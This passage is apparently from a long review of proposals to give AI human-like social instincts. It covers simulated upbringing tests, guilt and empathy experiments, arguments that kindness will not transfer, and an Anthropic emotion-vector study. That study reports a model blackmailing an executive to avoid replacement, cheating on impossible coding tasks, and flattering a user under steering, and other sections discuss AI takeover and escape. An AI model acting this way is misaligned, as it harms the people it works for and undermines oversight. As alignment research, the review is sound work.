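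In a final test of the most promising designs, one agent would gain overwhelming power and have to choose between giving up its own life to resurrect and permanently empower all the others, or ruling forever at the cost of everyone else's lives. Cannell intends this to model the choice a real AGI might face between humanity and itself. Developers could then take the losing agents out of the simulation, show them the worlds that different winners had produced, and ask which one they would like to live in.

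The tests are informative only if the agents believe their world is real. Cannell would raise them in primitive societies that have no computers and no concept of a simulation. Magic would replace technology, so developers could still see how the agents handle something equivalent to a nuclear weapon. He worries more about religion than about escape. Agents who believed that a god rewards good deeds after death would have a selfish reason to behave well, so the judges could not easily tell whether they were altruistic. Writers would have to create belief systems for these worlds that have no divine judgement, or have gods who judge by rules unrelated to altruism.

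In *Blog post review*, a reviewer on the Bayesian Investor blog considered such tests valuable but expected them to need too much computing power to be practical. A simulated village might be enough to expose many kinds of psychopathy, but it would take a much larger population to find out how an AI treats outsiders. An agent raised in a small world with few resources might also be less ambitious than it would be in the real one. It may have taken evolution half a billion years to produce the inborn nudges that make people altruistic, and finding replacements by trial and error would require a great many simulations. Cannell estimates that 1,000 high-end graphics chips could run between 100 and 1,000 agents in real time, but only if the agents shared most of their memories and skills. The reviewer expected this sharing to conflict with the need to test many different sets of instincts.

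The reviewer also asked what kind of altruism the AI would learn. Human altruism is partly a display for other people, and an AI that learned the same mixture of care and display might put effort into looking caring. The reviewer's example was mind uploading, in which a computer runs a copy of a person's brain. An AI with a strong wish to look good might persuade people that its copies were faithful when they lacked some important inner quality. A simulated village would not reveal this, because the people being persuaded could not see the difference either.

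### How much is innate, and what the AI should aim at

Byrnes replied to Cannell in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), which includes Cannell's answers. They agree that researchers should understand human social instincts well enough to write them as code. Byrnes called proxy matching "very much on the right track", but thought the instincts were more complicated than Cannell did. He guessed that Cannell expected about five separate innate reactions, while Byrnes himself expected about thirty. If so, Cannell might hope to write a good enough list by reasoning alone, while Byrnes foresaw a long project with surprising results. Cannell answered that he too expected a big research project, mostly on sexual attraction and the instincts that support altruism, and that much of the work would be testing these mechanisms in simulations. He had also accepted Byrnes's estimate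 that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of pseudocode.

They disagree more sharply about particular motives. Cannell holds that the desire for status is not innate. In his view, a small child discovers that its parents' moods and beliefs greatly affect what happens to it, so it tries to influence them, just as it earlier learned to control its own limbs. Byrnes believes evolution built in a separate drive. He points out that quick-tempered people may benefit because others learn not to cross them, yet they lose their temper without having worked this out. Cannell accepts that anger is innate, but regards revenge as ordinary planning by an angry person.

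Byrnes relies on the wish for approval to keep a sympathetic AI from forcing happiness on people. If people want approval only because it gives them influence, an AI with the same motive might stop caring what anyone thinks once it was powerful enough to ignore them. If people want approval for its own sake, programmers can copy a motive that doesn't depend on the AI being weak.

Byrnes also objects to human empowerment as a goal. People want power and options mainly as a way to get other things, such as friendship, beauty and fun. An AI that wanted humanity to have as many options as possible in the future would prefer that people not use any up. Worse, it would have a reason to change people so that they no longer wanted to. Byrnes imagines that it might replace friendship with a system of automatic contracts that coordinated people more efficiently, and remove the feelings that had made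 friendship worth having.

Cannell answered that designers could set a date for the goal, since an AI that maximised people's empowerment in 2048 would not care how they used it in 2049. He would also have the AI learn people's short-term wishes directly, and use a cautious definition of humanity that ruled out large changes to what people are. Byrnes agreed that a fixed date removes the problem he had raised. But each fix adds something that designers must specify correctly, and empowerment was appealing because it left them little to specify. Byrnes suspects that the empowerment goal would be unnecessary or even harmful once an AI had the right additional goals, since an AI that wanted people to flourish would give them power anyway.

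### Whom a simulated upbringing would teach an AI to care about

Byrnes thinks simulated tests are an excellent idea and wants researchers to start building the tools for them now, but as an extra layer of protection, not as a way to discover a safe design. Researchers who have a theory of why an AI should turn out kind can use a simulation to test the theory where it seems most likely to fail. Without a theory, they can only adjust the training until the agents behave well in the simulation, and the same training might produce something different outside. Keeping the agents ignorant of computers so that they can't escape increases this risk, because it makes them different from any AI that people would want to use. Cannell replied that the values of people born in the year 0 fit with other people's about as well as the values of people born in 2000 do, and that a method less robust than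 the human brain would not be worth having.

The two men also argued over whom such agents would care about. Byrnes expected agents that grew up together, with similar power and reasons to cooperate, to develop social feelings towards one another but not necessarily towards humans. Their drives would depend on rough cues of another agent's presence, and nobody can say in advance whether humans would trigger those cues. The agents might treat humans as members of their own group, as a rival group, or as things to which social feelings do not apply. People keep some animals as companions and factory-farm others, so having social instincts does not determine who benefits from them.

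Cannell thought it would be strange if an AI raised among realistic simulated humans failed to recognise real ones, since it would need a very specific way of telling the two apart. He added that people readily see minds in animals and even in lifeless objects, so such recognition tends to be too broad rather than too narrow. His argument about recognition is convincing, but recognition does not guarantee care, since slave-owners recognised their slaves as human. Whether an agent cares about the people it recognises depends on what else it has learned about them, and the AI would learn that real humans had built its world and deceived it about what that world was. Cannell's tests could include strangers, enemies and weaker species, but they could not include the AI's discovery that it had been in a simulation unless the developers let it find out, which would spoil the test.

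### Maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, brought a simpler version of the idea to a wide audience in August 2025, when he proposed at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that developers build "maternal instincts" into AI. He thought trying to keep AI submissive would fail, because a system much smarter than people would find ways around their control. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being influencing a more intelligent one was a baby influencing its mother, which it can do because she cares about it. He also expected that an AI with such instincts would want to keep them, because it would not want people to die.

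Hinton said he did not know how to do this technically and urged researchers to work on it. Byrnes's programme is an attempt to find a method. Parenting may be a better starting point than compassion in general, because neuroscientists have already identified some of the cells that coordinate parental behaviour in rodents.

Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said at the same conference that Hinton had framed the problem wrongly. She wants AI that preserves people's dignity and their power to act for themselves. The comparison with a baby suggests a future in which people give that up. A baby can make its mother come, but she decides what it eats, where it goes and when it sleeps, and she often overrules it for its own good. Parents expect to stop doing this when the child grows up, but people would not grow up to match a superintelligence. In terms of Byrnes's drives, an AI mother would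 have plenty of sympathy, but Hinton's proposal includes nothing like the wish for approval.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described Hinton's idea as a simplified version of his own proposal, in which engineers build AI systems that can only pursue the objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails. He named submission to humans and empathy as the two most important guardrails. Hinton, however, had proposed maternal care as a replacement for submission because he did not believe submission would last.

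Most mothers would also put their own child ahead of a stranger's, so a world with several AI mothers, each attached to a different company or country, could be violent. Designers would have to extend the instinct to everyone, which human mothers don't do.

### Rewards that count another agent's losses

Small experiments have begun to test parts of these proposals, but in each case the system's behaviour could have more than one cause. An agent may help another because its choices depend on how the other fares, or because its training happened to reward that action.

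In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) gave two artificial agents a penalty modelled on guilt. They took its size from a published brain-imaging study of 40 people. The participants repeatedly chose between a certain payoff and a 50/50 lottery, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for a partner as well, and rated their happiness from 0 to 100 every few rounds. Mehta and Shah estimated that a partner's bad result lowered a participant's happiness by 1.118 points more when the participant had made the choice than when the partner had. They used this difference as the guilt weight w.

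The agents played a similar game of 20 rounds and took turns to choose. When an agent chose the lottery and its partner did badly, its reward became

reward = (own payoff − w × partner's shortfall) / 30

The shortfall is how far the partner's payoff fell below the lottery's average. Suppose the lottery pays 25 or −5, averaging 10. If the agent wins 25 and its partner gets −5, the shortfall is 15, and the reward is (25 − 1.118 × 15) / 30, or about 0.27. Without guilt, the reward would have been 0.83. For each of four guilt weights, Mehta and Shah trained a pair of agents for 20,000 games, then counted how often they chose the certain payoff in another 1,000 games.

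| Guilt weight | Share of safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 0.101 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.398 |
| 1.118 (from the happiness ratings) | 0.459 |
| Human participants choosing for two | 0.484 |

The agents with the human-derived weight came closest to the human figure, but it is doubtful that the human data explain this. The estimate of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39, so the data are compatible with a large positive weight, a large negative one, or none (p = 0.44). Mehta and Shah acknowledge this and treat the number only as a starting assumption. In the human data, the number measures points of happiness per bad result, while in the game it multiplies points of payoff, and there is no established way to convert between the two. Mehta and Shah trained each pair only once and tried no weight above 1.118, so a larger one might have fitted better. They used only the record of choices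 and ratings, not the brain scans.

The agents show behaviour that guilt would also produce, but they do not show guilt itself. Each one receives four inputs: the certain payoff, the two lottery payoffs and whether it is its turn. None of these describes how its partner is doing. The lottery's two payoffs lie about 15 points either side of the average, and the partner gets the lower one half the time, so the penalty takes an average of about 1.118 × 15 / 2, or 8.4 points, from the agent each time it gambles. A selfish agent that lost 8.4 points whenever it entered the lottery would learn to make much the same choices. The guilty pair also had a lower combined return than the selfish pair, 18.4 a game against 22.7, though they shared it more equally. A partner who cared about average winnings might have preferred the agent without guilt.

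The other agent's welfare has a more direct role in the work of Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent picks actions that it expects to bring about the outcomes it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty. Their agents played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other nothing. An empathy weight λ determines how an agent values a result:

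value = (1 − λ) × own payoff + λ × partner's payoff

If the partner cooperates, cooperation is worth 3 to the agent and defection is worth 5(1 − λ), so cooperation is better when λ is above 0.4. If the partner defects, cooperation is worth 5λ and defection is worth 1, so cooperation is better when λ is above 0.2. An agent with λ at 0.6 should therefore cooperate whatever its partner does.

Albarracin and colleagues compared three kinds of agent, with 25 runs for each pairing. Purely selfish agents (λ = 0) never cooperated with each other, even when they could learn to predict their partner. Agents that had the same ability to predict but also gave weight to their partner's payoff (λ = 0.6) cooperated with each other in 95 per cent of rounds. Prediction alone did not produce cooperation, which agrees with Byrnes's argument from sociopaths.

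Against a selfish partner, the empathic agent kept cooperating and earned almost nothing, as the arithmetic predicts, while its partner took nearly 5 points a round. In a further test against an opponent that always defected, it predicted each defection almost perfectly and cooperated anyway. Albarracin and colleagues suggest that an agent should adjust its empathy to the partner's behaviour, though they have not yet tried this here. An AI that withdrew its concern from anyone who treated it badly would be harder to exploit, but it might see people who tried to correct it or switch it off as bad partners and withdraw its concern from them too. Byrnes's plan to keep the friend-or-enemy signal above zero would limit this reaction but would leave the AI somewhat open to exploitation.

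These agents care in a limited sense, because the partner's payoff itself affects what they choose, even when that costs them. But the experimenters built in this care by hand. They set the value of λ and gave the agent a table of the partner's payoff for each outcome, so it never had to discover what was good for anyone. Cannell and Byrnes both find that discovery the hardest step. Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that their model shows what concern for others does but not where it comes from.

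The experiments also show that cooperation is poor evidence of care. In another test, an agent with λ at 0.3 faced a tit-for-tat partner, which copied the agent's previous move. When the agent considered only the current round, it cooperated 47 per cent of the time. When it looked one round further ahead, it cooperated 95 per cent of the time. Its concern for the partner had not changed, but it now took into account that the partner would return its cooperation.

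### Representing others as oneself

Byrnes theorizes that the brain reads other people's feelings by briefly reusing circuits that learned from its own feelings. Some critics think this is a quirk of the human brain that an AI would not share. Two lines of research examine whether artificial networks can represent themselves and others in the same way, and whether doing so makes them behave better.

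Mirror neurons fire both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. In a master's thesis at the University of Bath, *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) looked for something similar in small neural networks. In Wyrick's game, two characters, Frog and Toad, travel across rough ground that uses up their energy. A character without energy is stuck, and the screen cannot scroll on until both can move. The network chose Frog's move from four options: hop, jump for a fly to regain energy, leap over rough ground, or give energy to Toad. Wyrick generated about six million game positions, labelled each with approximately the best move, and trained the networks to reproduce the labels.

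Some units in the trained networks responded to distress in either character. In one network that Wyrick examined closely, 4 of the 17 units in the first layer were more active when either Frog or Toad had run out of energy than when neither had. The activation of one of these units rose from about 0.005 to about 0.04 when Toad was in distress, slightly more when Frog was, and to 0.10 when both were. The same code, a 9, marks distress for both characters, so a unit could show this pattern by responding to a 9 wherever it appeared.

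Wyrick then found that these units connect most distinctively to a second-layer unit that favours leaping, the move by which Frog saves itself. Another second-layer unit gets its input from units that respond specifically to Toad's distress, and it leads to helping. A third gets input from both kinds of unit and also leads to helping, which Wyrick interprets as a form of empathy. The mirror pattern was strongest early in training and faded as the networks kept improving, so it may be hard to rely on in a highly trained AI.

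These results do not show that the network cares. It helps because its training labels mark helping as the right action, in a game where Frog cannot get far without Toad. The experiment does show that a network may use the same representation for both its own trouble and another's, and that this shared representation can lead to self-protection as easily as to kindness. Human empathy has the same limitation, since someone who feels another person's distress may leave the room instead of helping.

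In 2024, Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at the company AE Studio trained language models to represent themselves and others in similar ways. Their method, called self-other overlap, was inspired by research on empathy in the brain. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether they referred to the model or to someone else, then adjusted the model so that its internal activity became more similar for the two prompts in each pair.

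To measure the effect, the researchers used a story about a burglar called Bob, who wants to steal a valuable object from one of two rooms. The model recommends a room to him, and the researchers counted its answer as deceptive if it sent him to the room with the cheap object. Deceptive answers fell from 73.6 per cent to 17.2 per cent in a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numerical weights). They fell from 100 per cent to 9.3 per cent in a model with 27 billion parameters, and from 100 per cent to 2.7 per cent in one with 78 billion. The two larger models lost a little of their general ability.

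The fall in deception is large, but care is a poor explanation of it. The model directs Bob, a burglar, to the valuables, whereas a person who cared about the owner would probably lie. A simpler explanation is that the training blurred the difference between what Bob wants and what the model wants, so the model recommended the room it would have chosen for itself. It would then give a true answer without any regard for Bob, the owner or honesty. In Byrnes's theory, the person signal marks a feeling as someone else's. Without that distinction, an agent could not tell whose needs it was serving. Even with it, the agent would still need a reason to want the other person to do well, and greater overlap does not supply one.

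## The argument that human kindness will not transfer

All the proposals described so far assume that an AI can have something close enough to human kindness for people to rely on. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think this is very unlikely. In their view, humans became kind through a long series of accidents that a machine built in another way will not share.

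### Soares's four propositions

Soares set out the argument in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), in response to the hopeful idea that a young mind that grows up among other agents, and is rewarded for treating them well, would commonly come to value kindness for its own sake. Supporters of this idea point out that natural selection has not turned everyone into a sociopath. They argue that people are good at spotting those who only pretend to care, and that the pretenders do worse, so real concern for others seems to be an advantage.

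Soares replies that kindness is only one way to get the benefits it brought our ancestors. Those who were kind had more children than their less kind siblings, presumably because other people trusted them and allied with them. An agent can win trust by adopting some of an ally's goals, but it could also build up a record of honesty. Software might also be able to let others inspect its thoughts or merge completely with a potential ally, which apes could not do.

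He next argues that human kindness depends on many details. An agent that adopts other agents' goals must settle how far to adopt them, how long to be patient, which kinds of cheating to mind, how to guard against fakers, and when to befriend someone rather than just tolerate them. Humans settled these matters in a particular ancestral environment, with brains made of slow neurons that work in parallel on a limited supply of calories. An AI that settled them differently might not be kind in any way people would recognise. For example, people know that power corrupts, but a slightly different sort of power might corrupt an AI, and nobody would know to watch for it.

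Empathy is Soares's main example of a human quirk. He thinks people probably model one another with the same machinery they use to model themselves, which is a convenient shortcut when brains are alike. Imagining another person's pain can then easily trigger one's own. An AI might have no single counterpart to pain, only several separate parts that together serve the same function, and its model of a suffering human might not connect to any of them. Soares uses the example to show that minds with different designs can respond very differently to the same training, not to prove that AIs will lack empathy.

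The fourth proposition is that kindness would probably not survive reflection. An AI that picked up some kindness in training would also notice and resolve conflicts among its own goals, and the result would depend heavily on how it resolved them. Suppose it is kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. A human who noticed such a gap in their own sympathy might extend that sympathy to distant strangers, but the AI might discard its kindness. Or the AI might be kind when it thinks about particular people, but conclude from abstract game theory that it should be ruthless, and act on that conclusion. Soares gives a human parallel in which reflection has a good result. Someone enjoys sneering at a rival group, has a slight doubt about it, and eventually stops, even though the pleasure was stronger than the doubt. A strong motive therefore does not necessarily last.

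### The argument in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares developed the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The economist Robin Hanson summarises its core in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. By his account, even if we know that evolution or training produced a mind, we can predict little about what it will want in new circumstances, just as nobody could easily have predicted that humans would like ice cream.

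*Human Values Are Contingent*, a chapter of the book's online supplement, applies this to kindness, which Yudkowsky and Soares call a "glorious accident". They guess that early humans needed to predict friends and rivals, and did it by using their own brains as a template. Imagining what someone else felt partly made them feel it too, which is why people wince when a rock lands on somebody else's toe. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts an AI model's weights during training, does not start with a human-like brain to reuse in this way, so the AI has to learn about people as something unlike itself.

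Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even evolved aliens would usually be kind. A species that became good at mathematics before it lived in large groups might calculate exactly how closely its members were related and help them accordingly, without ever needing a general feeling of goodwill. Yudkowsky and Soares would be saddened but not shocked to learn that only 1 per cent of alien species cared about outsiders, and they think an AI is much less likely to care than an alien.

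Accidents of culture also shaped human kindness. Yudkowsky and Soares say the Christian belief that God made all people played an important part in ending slavery, and that nobody knows whether humanity would have come to value everyone equally without such a belief. They conclude that developers can't simply raise an AI like a child, because culture had its effects by acting on human brains.

They compare this to building a robot arm. Engineers make robot arms out of metal and power them with electricity, and these work well without soft skin or blood, though someone who had seen only living arms might expect them to need both.

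### Kindness by default and kindness on purpose

People often confuse two claims that this argument might support. The first is that kindness will not arise in an AI unless its designers try to produce it. The second is that designers cannot copy kindness on purpose. The robot arm analogy supports only the first claim. Engineers building a crane will not give it blood by accident, but someone could deliberately build an arm with artificial blood vessels. Soares's four propositions also differ in which claim they support.

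| Proposition | Does it count against kindness by default? | Does it count against deliberate copying? |
|---|---|---|
| Other strategies can win trust | Yes | No, because the designers choose which mechanism to install |
| Human kindness depends on many details | Yes | Only if small errors in the details do great harm |
| Empathy may reuse the machinery of self-modelling | Yes, if the AI's design is unlike a brain | Partly, because designers would have to build that machinery or replace it |
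| Kindness may not survive reflection | Yes | Yes, because a copied motive could be lost in the same way |

Yudkowsky and Soares do not rule out deliberate copying. In *Human Values Are Contingent* they write that getting an AI to want the right things "doesn't seem theoretically impossible", and that they would expect researchers with many decades and unlimited retries to find ways to make the problem more solvable. They object that researchers have neither. Byrnes cannot easily dismiss this objection, because he plans for a scenario in which rival groups are only months behind and a failed attempt might be the last.

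### Replies from those who would copy it

Byrnes agrees that AI would not become kind by default. Commenting on Soares's essay, he strongly agreed that nobody should try to get kind AIs through a blind, evolution-like search in an environment that rewards cooperation. He also thought that giving an AI exact copies of human drives would almost certainly be a very bad plan, partly because of Soares's point about empathy. He argues instead that researchers who understood how a drive works could adapt it to a machine, or find a different mechanism that led to a similar result.

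This answers the objection in principle, but adapting a drive safely requires a theory of how innate drives combine with experience, which no one has written yet. Soares's propositions do not show that researchers cannot develop one.

The point about empathy is weaker against Byrnes than against most AI developers. A brain-like AGI would by definition learn in much the same way as a human cortex, so its designers could try to reproduce the shared machinery. However, the method Byrnes leans towards, labelling the AI's learned concepts of emotion, would not rely on that machinery.

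Other critics of Soares think that kindness has a basin of attraction, meaning a range of starting points from which a mind would end up kind. If that range is wide, an inexact copy will be enough. One reader took this view after reviewing most of the essays on shard theory, which holds that a learner's values are many separate influences on its decisions, built up by reinforcement. The reader agreed that kindness will not appear by default, but argued that the ancestral environment matters only through the brain it produced, so engineers who understand that brain can ignore its history. The reader added that if kindness requires shared circuits for oneself and others, engineers will know that they must build those circuits.

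In reply to the point about reflection, the same reader argued that an agent that already values altruism, and approves of valuing it, will try not to resolve its inner conflicts in ways that would foreseeably destroy its altruism. This is plausible, but it applies only to an agent that has reached that stage, and the reader conceded that getting there is probably not easy. Byrnes also strongly agreed with Soares that things can go wrong when an AI reflects.

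Nobody has measured how much an AI's kindness could differ from a human's without becoming harmful. Soares lists many possible differences, but the list does not show that most of them would be harmful. Many people are decent despite differing greatly in patience, trust and forgiveness. This suggests that people can vary somewhat and still be kind, but they all have human brains, so it is weak evidence about larger differences. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite lesson from human variety, arguing that an engineer who needed a reliable result would be alarmed by a process that produced such different characters.

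### Whether an AI would care slightly

Paul Christiano thinks that Soares and Yudkowsky exaggerate even the claim about defaults. He argued with Soares about it under *But why would the AI kill us?*, where Soares explains why an AI that was truly indifferent to people would kill them. Such an AI could burn living things for energy or enclose the sun, and it would have a reason to stop humanity from building a rival. Some horses survived the invention of the car because some people like horses, but Soares thinks that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

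Christiano replied that an AI with most of the universe to use would give up very little by sparing humanity. He guessed that it would lose between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, mainly because its industrial growth would be delayed by something like a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things they care little about, such as respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He thought an AI's preferences would probably be messy too, and might well include slight concern for the civilisation that made it. He put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 per cent, not 99, and thought people were more likely to die in a conflict between AIs than through an AI's indifference.

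In a later exchange, Christiano argued that if Yudkowsky can list ten accidents that each made humans kinder, then kindness has many possible causes, and other minds will have helpful accidents of their own. Whether this works depends on how the causes combine. If there are five independent causes, each with an even chance of occurring, kindness appears about 97 per cent of the time when any one is enough, but about 3 per cent of the time when all five are necessary. Christiano thinks the causes add up. The supplement's account of empathy is closer to the case where every cause is necessary, since the need to predict others, the similarity of brains and the leak into one's own feelings all had to occur. Neither side has shown which description is right.

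Christiano found one argument for Soares's side compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while people were still not very clever, and if it had kept shaping them as people became cleverer, it would eventually have made people less kind. Developers do keep training AIs as the AIs become more capable. Christiano thought this continued training would remove kindness only if being kind put an AI at a disadvantage in training.

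Soares's main answer was that an AI could care about people in many ways that would do them no good. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another chapter of the book's supplement, gives examples. An AI might grant every human wish, including a wish for humanity's destruction, or hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Even people who love nature would probably change it if they could, for instance by altering the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that liked humans might alter humans too.

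Christiano answered that if ordinary people tried to help a weaker species and learned that it hated the help, they would try something else. He added that they would not need a perfect theory of its deepest wishes to avoid killing it. Soares partly conceded, allowing that a random AI had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping people alive while warping them into something it preferred.

Later estimates are just as far apart. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimates an 85 per cent chance that AIs which had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, including motives that come from trading with others who care about humans, such as aliens. He thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough, so the chance that a motive exists and is enough is roughly 70 per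 cent. He puts the chance of human extinction after a takeover at about 25 per cent. A commenter who accepted his reasoning put the chance of even slight care at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The commenter put the chance of care that came from training at only about 1 per cent, because developers skilled enough to make an AI truly care about people would also have prevented the takeover. All these figures are guesses, and Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort.

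If Christiano is right, a failed attempt to copy kindness might still leave an AI that spares people, though it would not leave them in charge of their future. But Soares's examples of misdirected care apply with more force to a deliberate copy, because its designers would make the care strong. An AI that spent a billionth of its resources on a mistaken idea of human welfare might do limited damage, but one with that idea as its main goal would remake the world around it. The remaining objection to Byrnes is therefore that the copy may be inaccurate, and his own example of an AI that keeps everyone on heroin shows that he takes this seriously.

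### Whether human instincts are worth copying

A separate objection is that human instincts are a poor model, even if designers can copy them. People can be cruel, and they favour their own group. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. Their argument is about preferences, but it applies at least as directly to drives, because natural selection shaped the drives first.

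An evolutionary debunking argument uses the origin of a value to undermine it. Dale and Saad give the example of a woman who believes baobabs are native to Australia, then discovers that someone gave her a pill designed to make her believe it. The belief could still be true, but she has lost her reason for holding it. Debunkers say evolution acted like the pill, because it favoured values that helped people leave descendants, whether or not those values were correct. Some philosophers use the argument only against particular values, such as the wish for retribution or the preference for one's own species, while others use it against all moral values.

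The usual reply is that designers can edit the drives. Byrnes, for example, would keep the friend-or-enemy signal F above zero. This deals with cruelty better than with tribalism. If F is +0.5 for a friend and +0.1 for a stranger, the AI will not want the stranger to suffer, but the friend's feelings will still count five times as much. Designers could fix F at the same value for everybody, but Byrnes's account of pride depends on the AI admiring some people more than others.

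Editing also requires a standard for deciding which drives are good, and the designers' standards come from evolution too. This is not a serious problem if the debunking arguments affect only some values, because designers can use the rest to correct the affected ones. If the arguments defeat all values, designers have no standard for editing, but they also have no justified goal to install in a controlled AGI, so this is no reason to prefer another plan to copying. Dale and Saad consider the versions that defeat all values arguably the least plausible.

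They also warn that an AI might apply debunking arguments to itself, a danger that editing would not remove. It would know that programmers had chosen its drives, and a social-instinct AGI would also know that they had copied those drives from a species that evolved to reproduce. People sometimes abandon a religion or a political cause when they decide that someone pressed it on them unfairly. Even good training might have bad results, since an AI that had learned to discount prejudice against other species as a product of tribal instincts might discount the importance of friends and family for the same reason. This is a specific form of Soares's worry about reflection.

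Dale and Saad don't think developers could hide such arguments from a capable AI, which could work them out for itself and might treat the concealment as a reason to change its values. They recommend building AIs that err on the side of changing their values too little, since an AI that wrongly gave up its concern for people could do irreversible harm. They also suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with different philosophical outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. They hope no single argument would mislead all of them. A parliament whose members all had the same copied drives would offer less protection, because an argument that undermined one member's kindness might undermine everyone's.

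## The argument that learning from human text is enough

A critic could accept everything Byrnes says about the brain and still think his project unnecessary. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are large language models, which contain nothing like a hypothalamus, yet they can explain what kindness requires and are usually considerate in conversation. They learned this from human writing, and their developers then refined it with written principles and feedback. On this view, human writing already expresses people's values, and AI can learn them from it without engineers knowing which neurons make someone wince at a friend's injury.

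### Where a reward could enter a language model

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model works through an enormous amount of text, most of it by people, and learns to predict each word from the words before it. If the model gives the correct next word a probability p, its error is

loss = −ln p

The loss is about 1.39 when p is 0.25 and about 0.69 when p is 0.5. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss.

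Nothing in this rule resembles an innate drive. It penalises the model as much for failing to predict a cruel remark as for failing to predict a kind one, and the model takes no actions whose results could be good or bad for anyone. In Byrnes's theory, a baby has drives before it has concepts, whereas a language model has concepts of friendship and spite before anyone gives it a goal.

Reward can enter in the second stage, post-training, when developers teach the model to act as an assistant. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a request, each answer gets a score, and the algorithm makes answers like the highest-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a person, a second model that compares the answer with written principles, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers could add a copied social drive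 at this stage as another way to score answers.

A critic can reply that written principles make a social drive copied from the brain redundant. A pretrained model already connects the word "honest" with countless examples, so developers can write what they want in English and have the model apply it. This removes much of the symbol grounding problem.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has taken this approach furthest in public. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character the company wants Claude to have. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the document to produce artificial training examples and to rank Claude's answers. The constitution includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons, but relies mainly on explaining the company's reasons.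 Anthropic thinks explanations make training more likely to cultivate good values, but publishing the document does not test this.

### Emotion concepts that change behaviour

The sociopaths Byrnes describes can pass an ethics quiz without caring about the answers, so a model's ability to discuss kindness is weak evidence that it cares about being kind. Better evidence would show that the human concepts inside a model affect its behavior. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues found such an effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026).

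The researchers, at Anthropic, had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate". They recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged the activity for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They call the resulting pattern for each emotion an emotion vector. The vectors respond to meaning, not just to emotional words. When the researchers changed only the dose in a user's message about taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose became dangerous.

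They then strengthened or weakened the vectors, a technique called steering. In one experiment, the model chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Strengthening the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average. With that increase, the model would choose the activity about 77 per cent of the time over one it had previously liked equally. Strengthening the "hostile" vector lowered ratings by 303 points.

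In a second experiment, an early version of the model acted as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned that another AI was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair.

| Change to the model's internal activity | Runs in which it blackmailed the executive |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| "Desperate" strengthened | 72% |
| "Desperate" weakened | 0% |
| "Calm" strengthened | 0% |
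| "Calm" weakened | 66% |

Cheating on impossible programming tasks also rose, from about 5 per cent of attempts with "desperate" strongly suppressed to about 70 per cent with it strongly boosted, often with no sign of distress in what the model wrote.

These results support the critic on an important point. The model acquired internal states that function in some ways like human emotions, and it did so from text alone, without anyone copying a brain circuit. The vectors seem to come largely from pretraining. The pretrained model had much the same preferences as the finished one, except that post-training made it less willing to do harmful things. The finished model's "loving" vector also became more active before it replied to a user, whatever the user's mood.

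But the model learned desperation the same way it learned love. Byrnes would leave spite out of an AI's drives, while a developer who trains on human writing gets every motive that people have written about. Post-training did reduce the activity of the "spiteful" vector. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary for general readers, suggests going further by choosing pretraining text that shows people coping well under pressure. The "loving" vector could also do harm. When a user believed that his paintings foretold disasters, the model normally suggested coincidence, but with "loving" strengthened it encouraged him to treat the paintings as a gift. Weakening "loving" made the model less flattering but harsher. Byrnes expects a similar trade-off from the wish for approval, so learning from text has not avoided this kind of trade-off.

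The study is weaker evidence about ordinary use. Steering forces a model into states it might rarely reach on its own, and the researchers used an early version because the finished model too often recognised the blackmail scenario as a test. They also found no lasting emotional state. The vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, so when the model writes a story, they track the characters' emotions. The researchers add that their findings don't show that the model feels anything.

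Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model represents the speaker's emotion separately from the other party's, and that it uses the same pair of representations for any two people. It can therefore keep someone else's distress apart from its own role, as the person signal does in Byrnes's theory. In principle, a developer could use the model's representation of the other party's happiness as a reward, which would be a crude Sympathy Reward. The researchers did not try this, and the obvious danger is that reinforcement learning might teach the model to change its reading of the person's mood instead of the mood itself.

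### A model that attacked while calling the attack harmful

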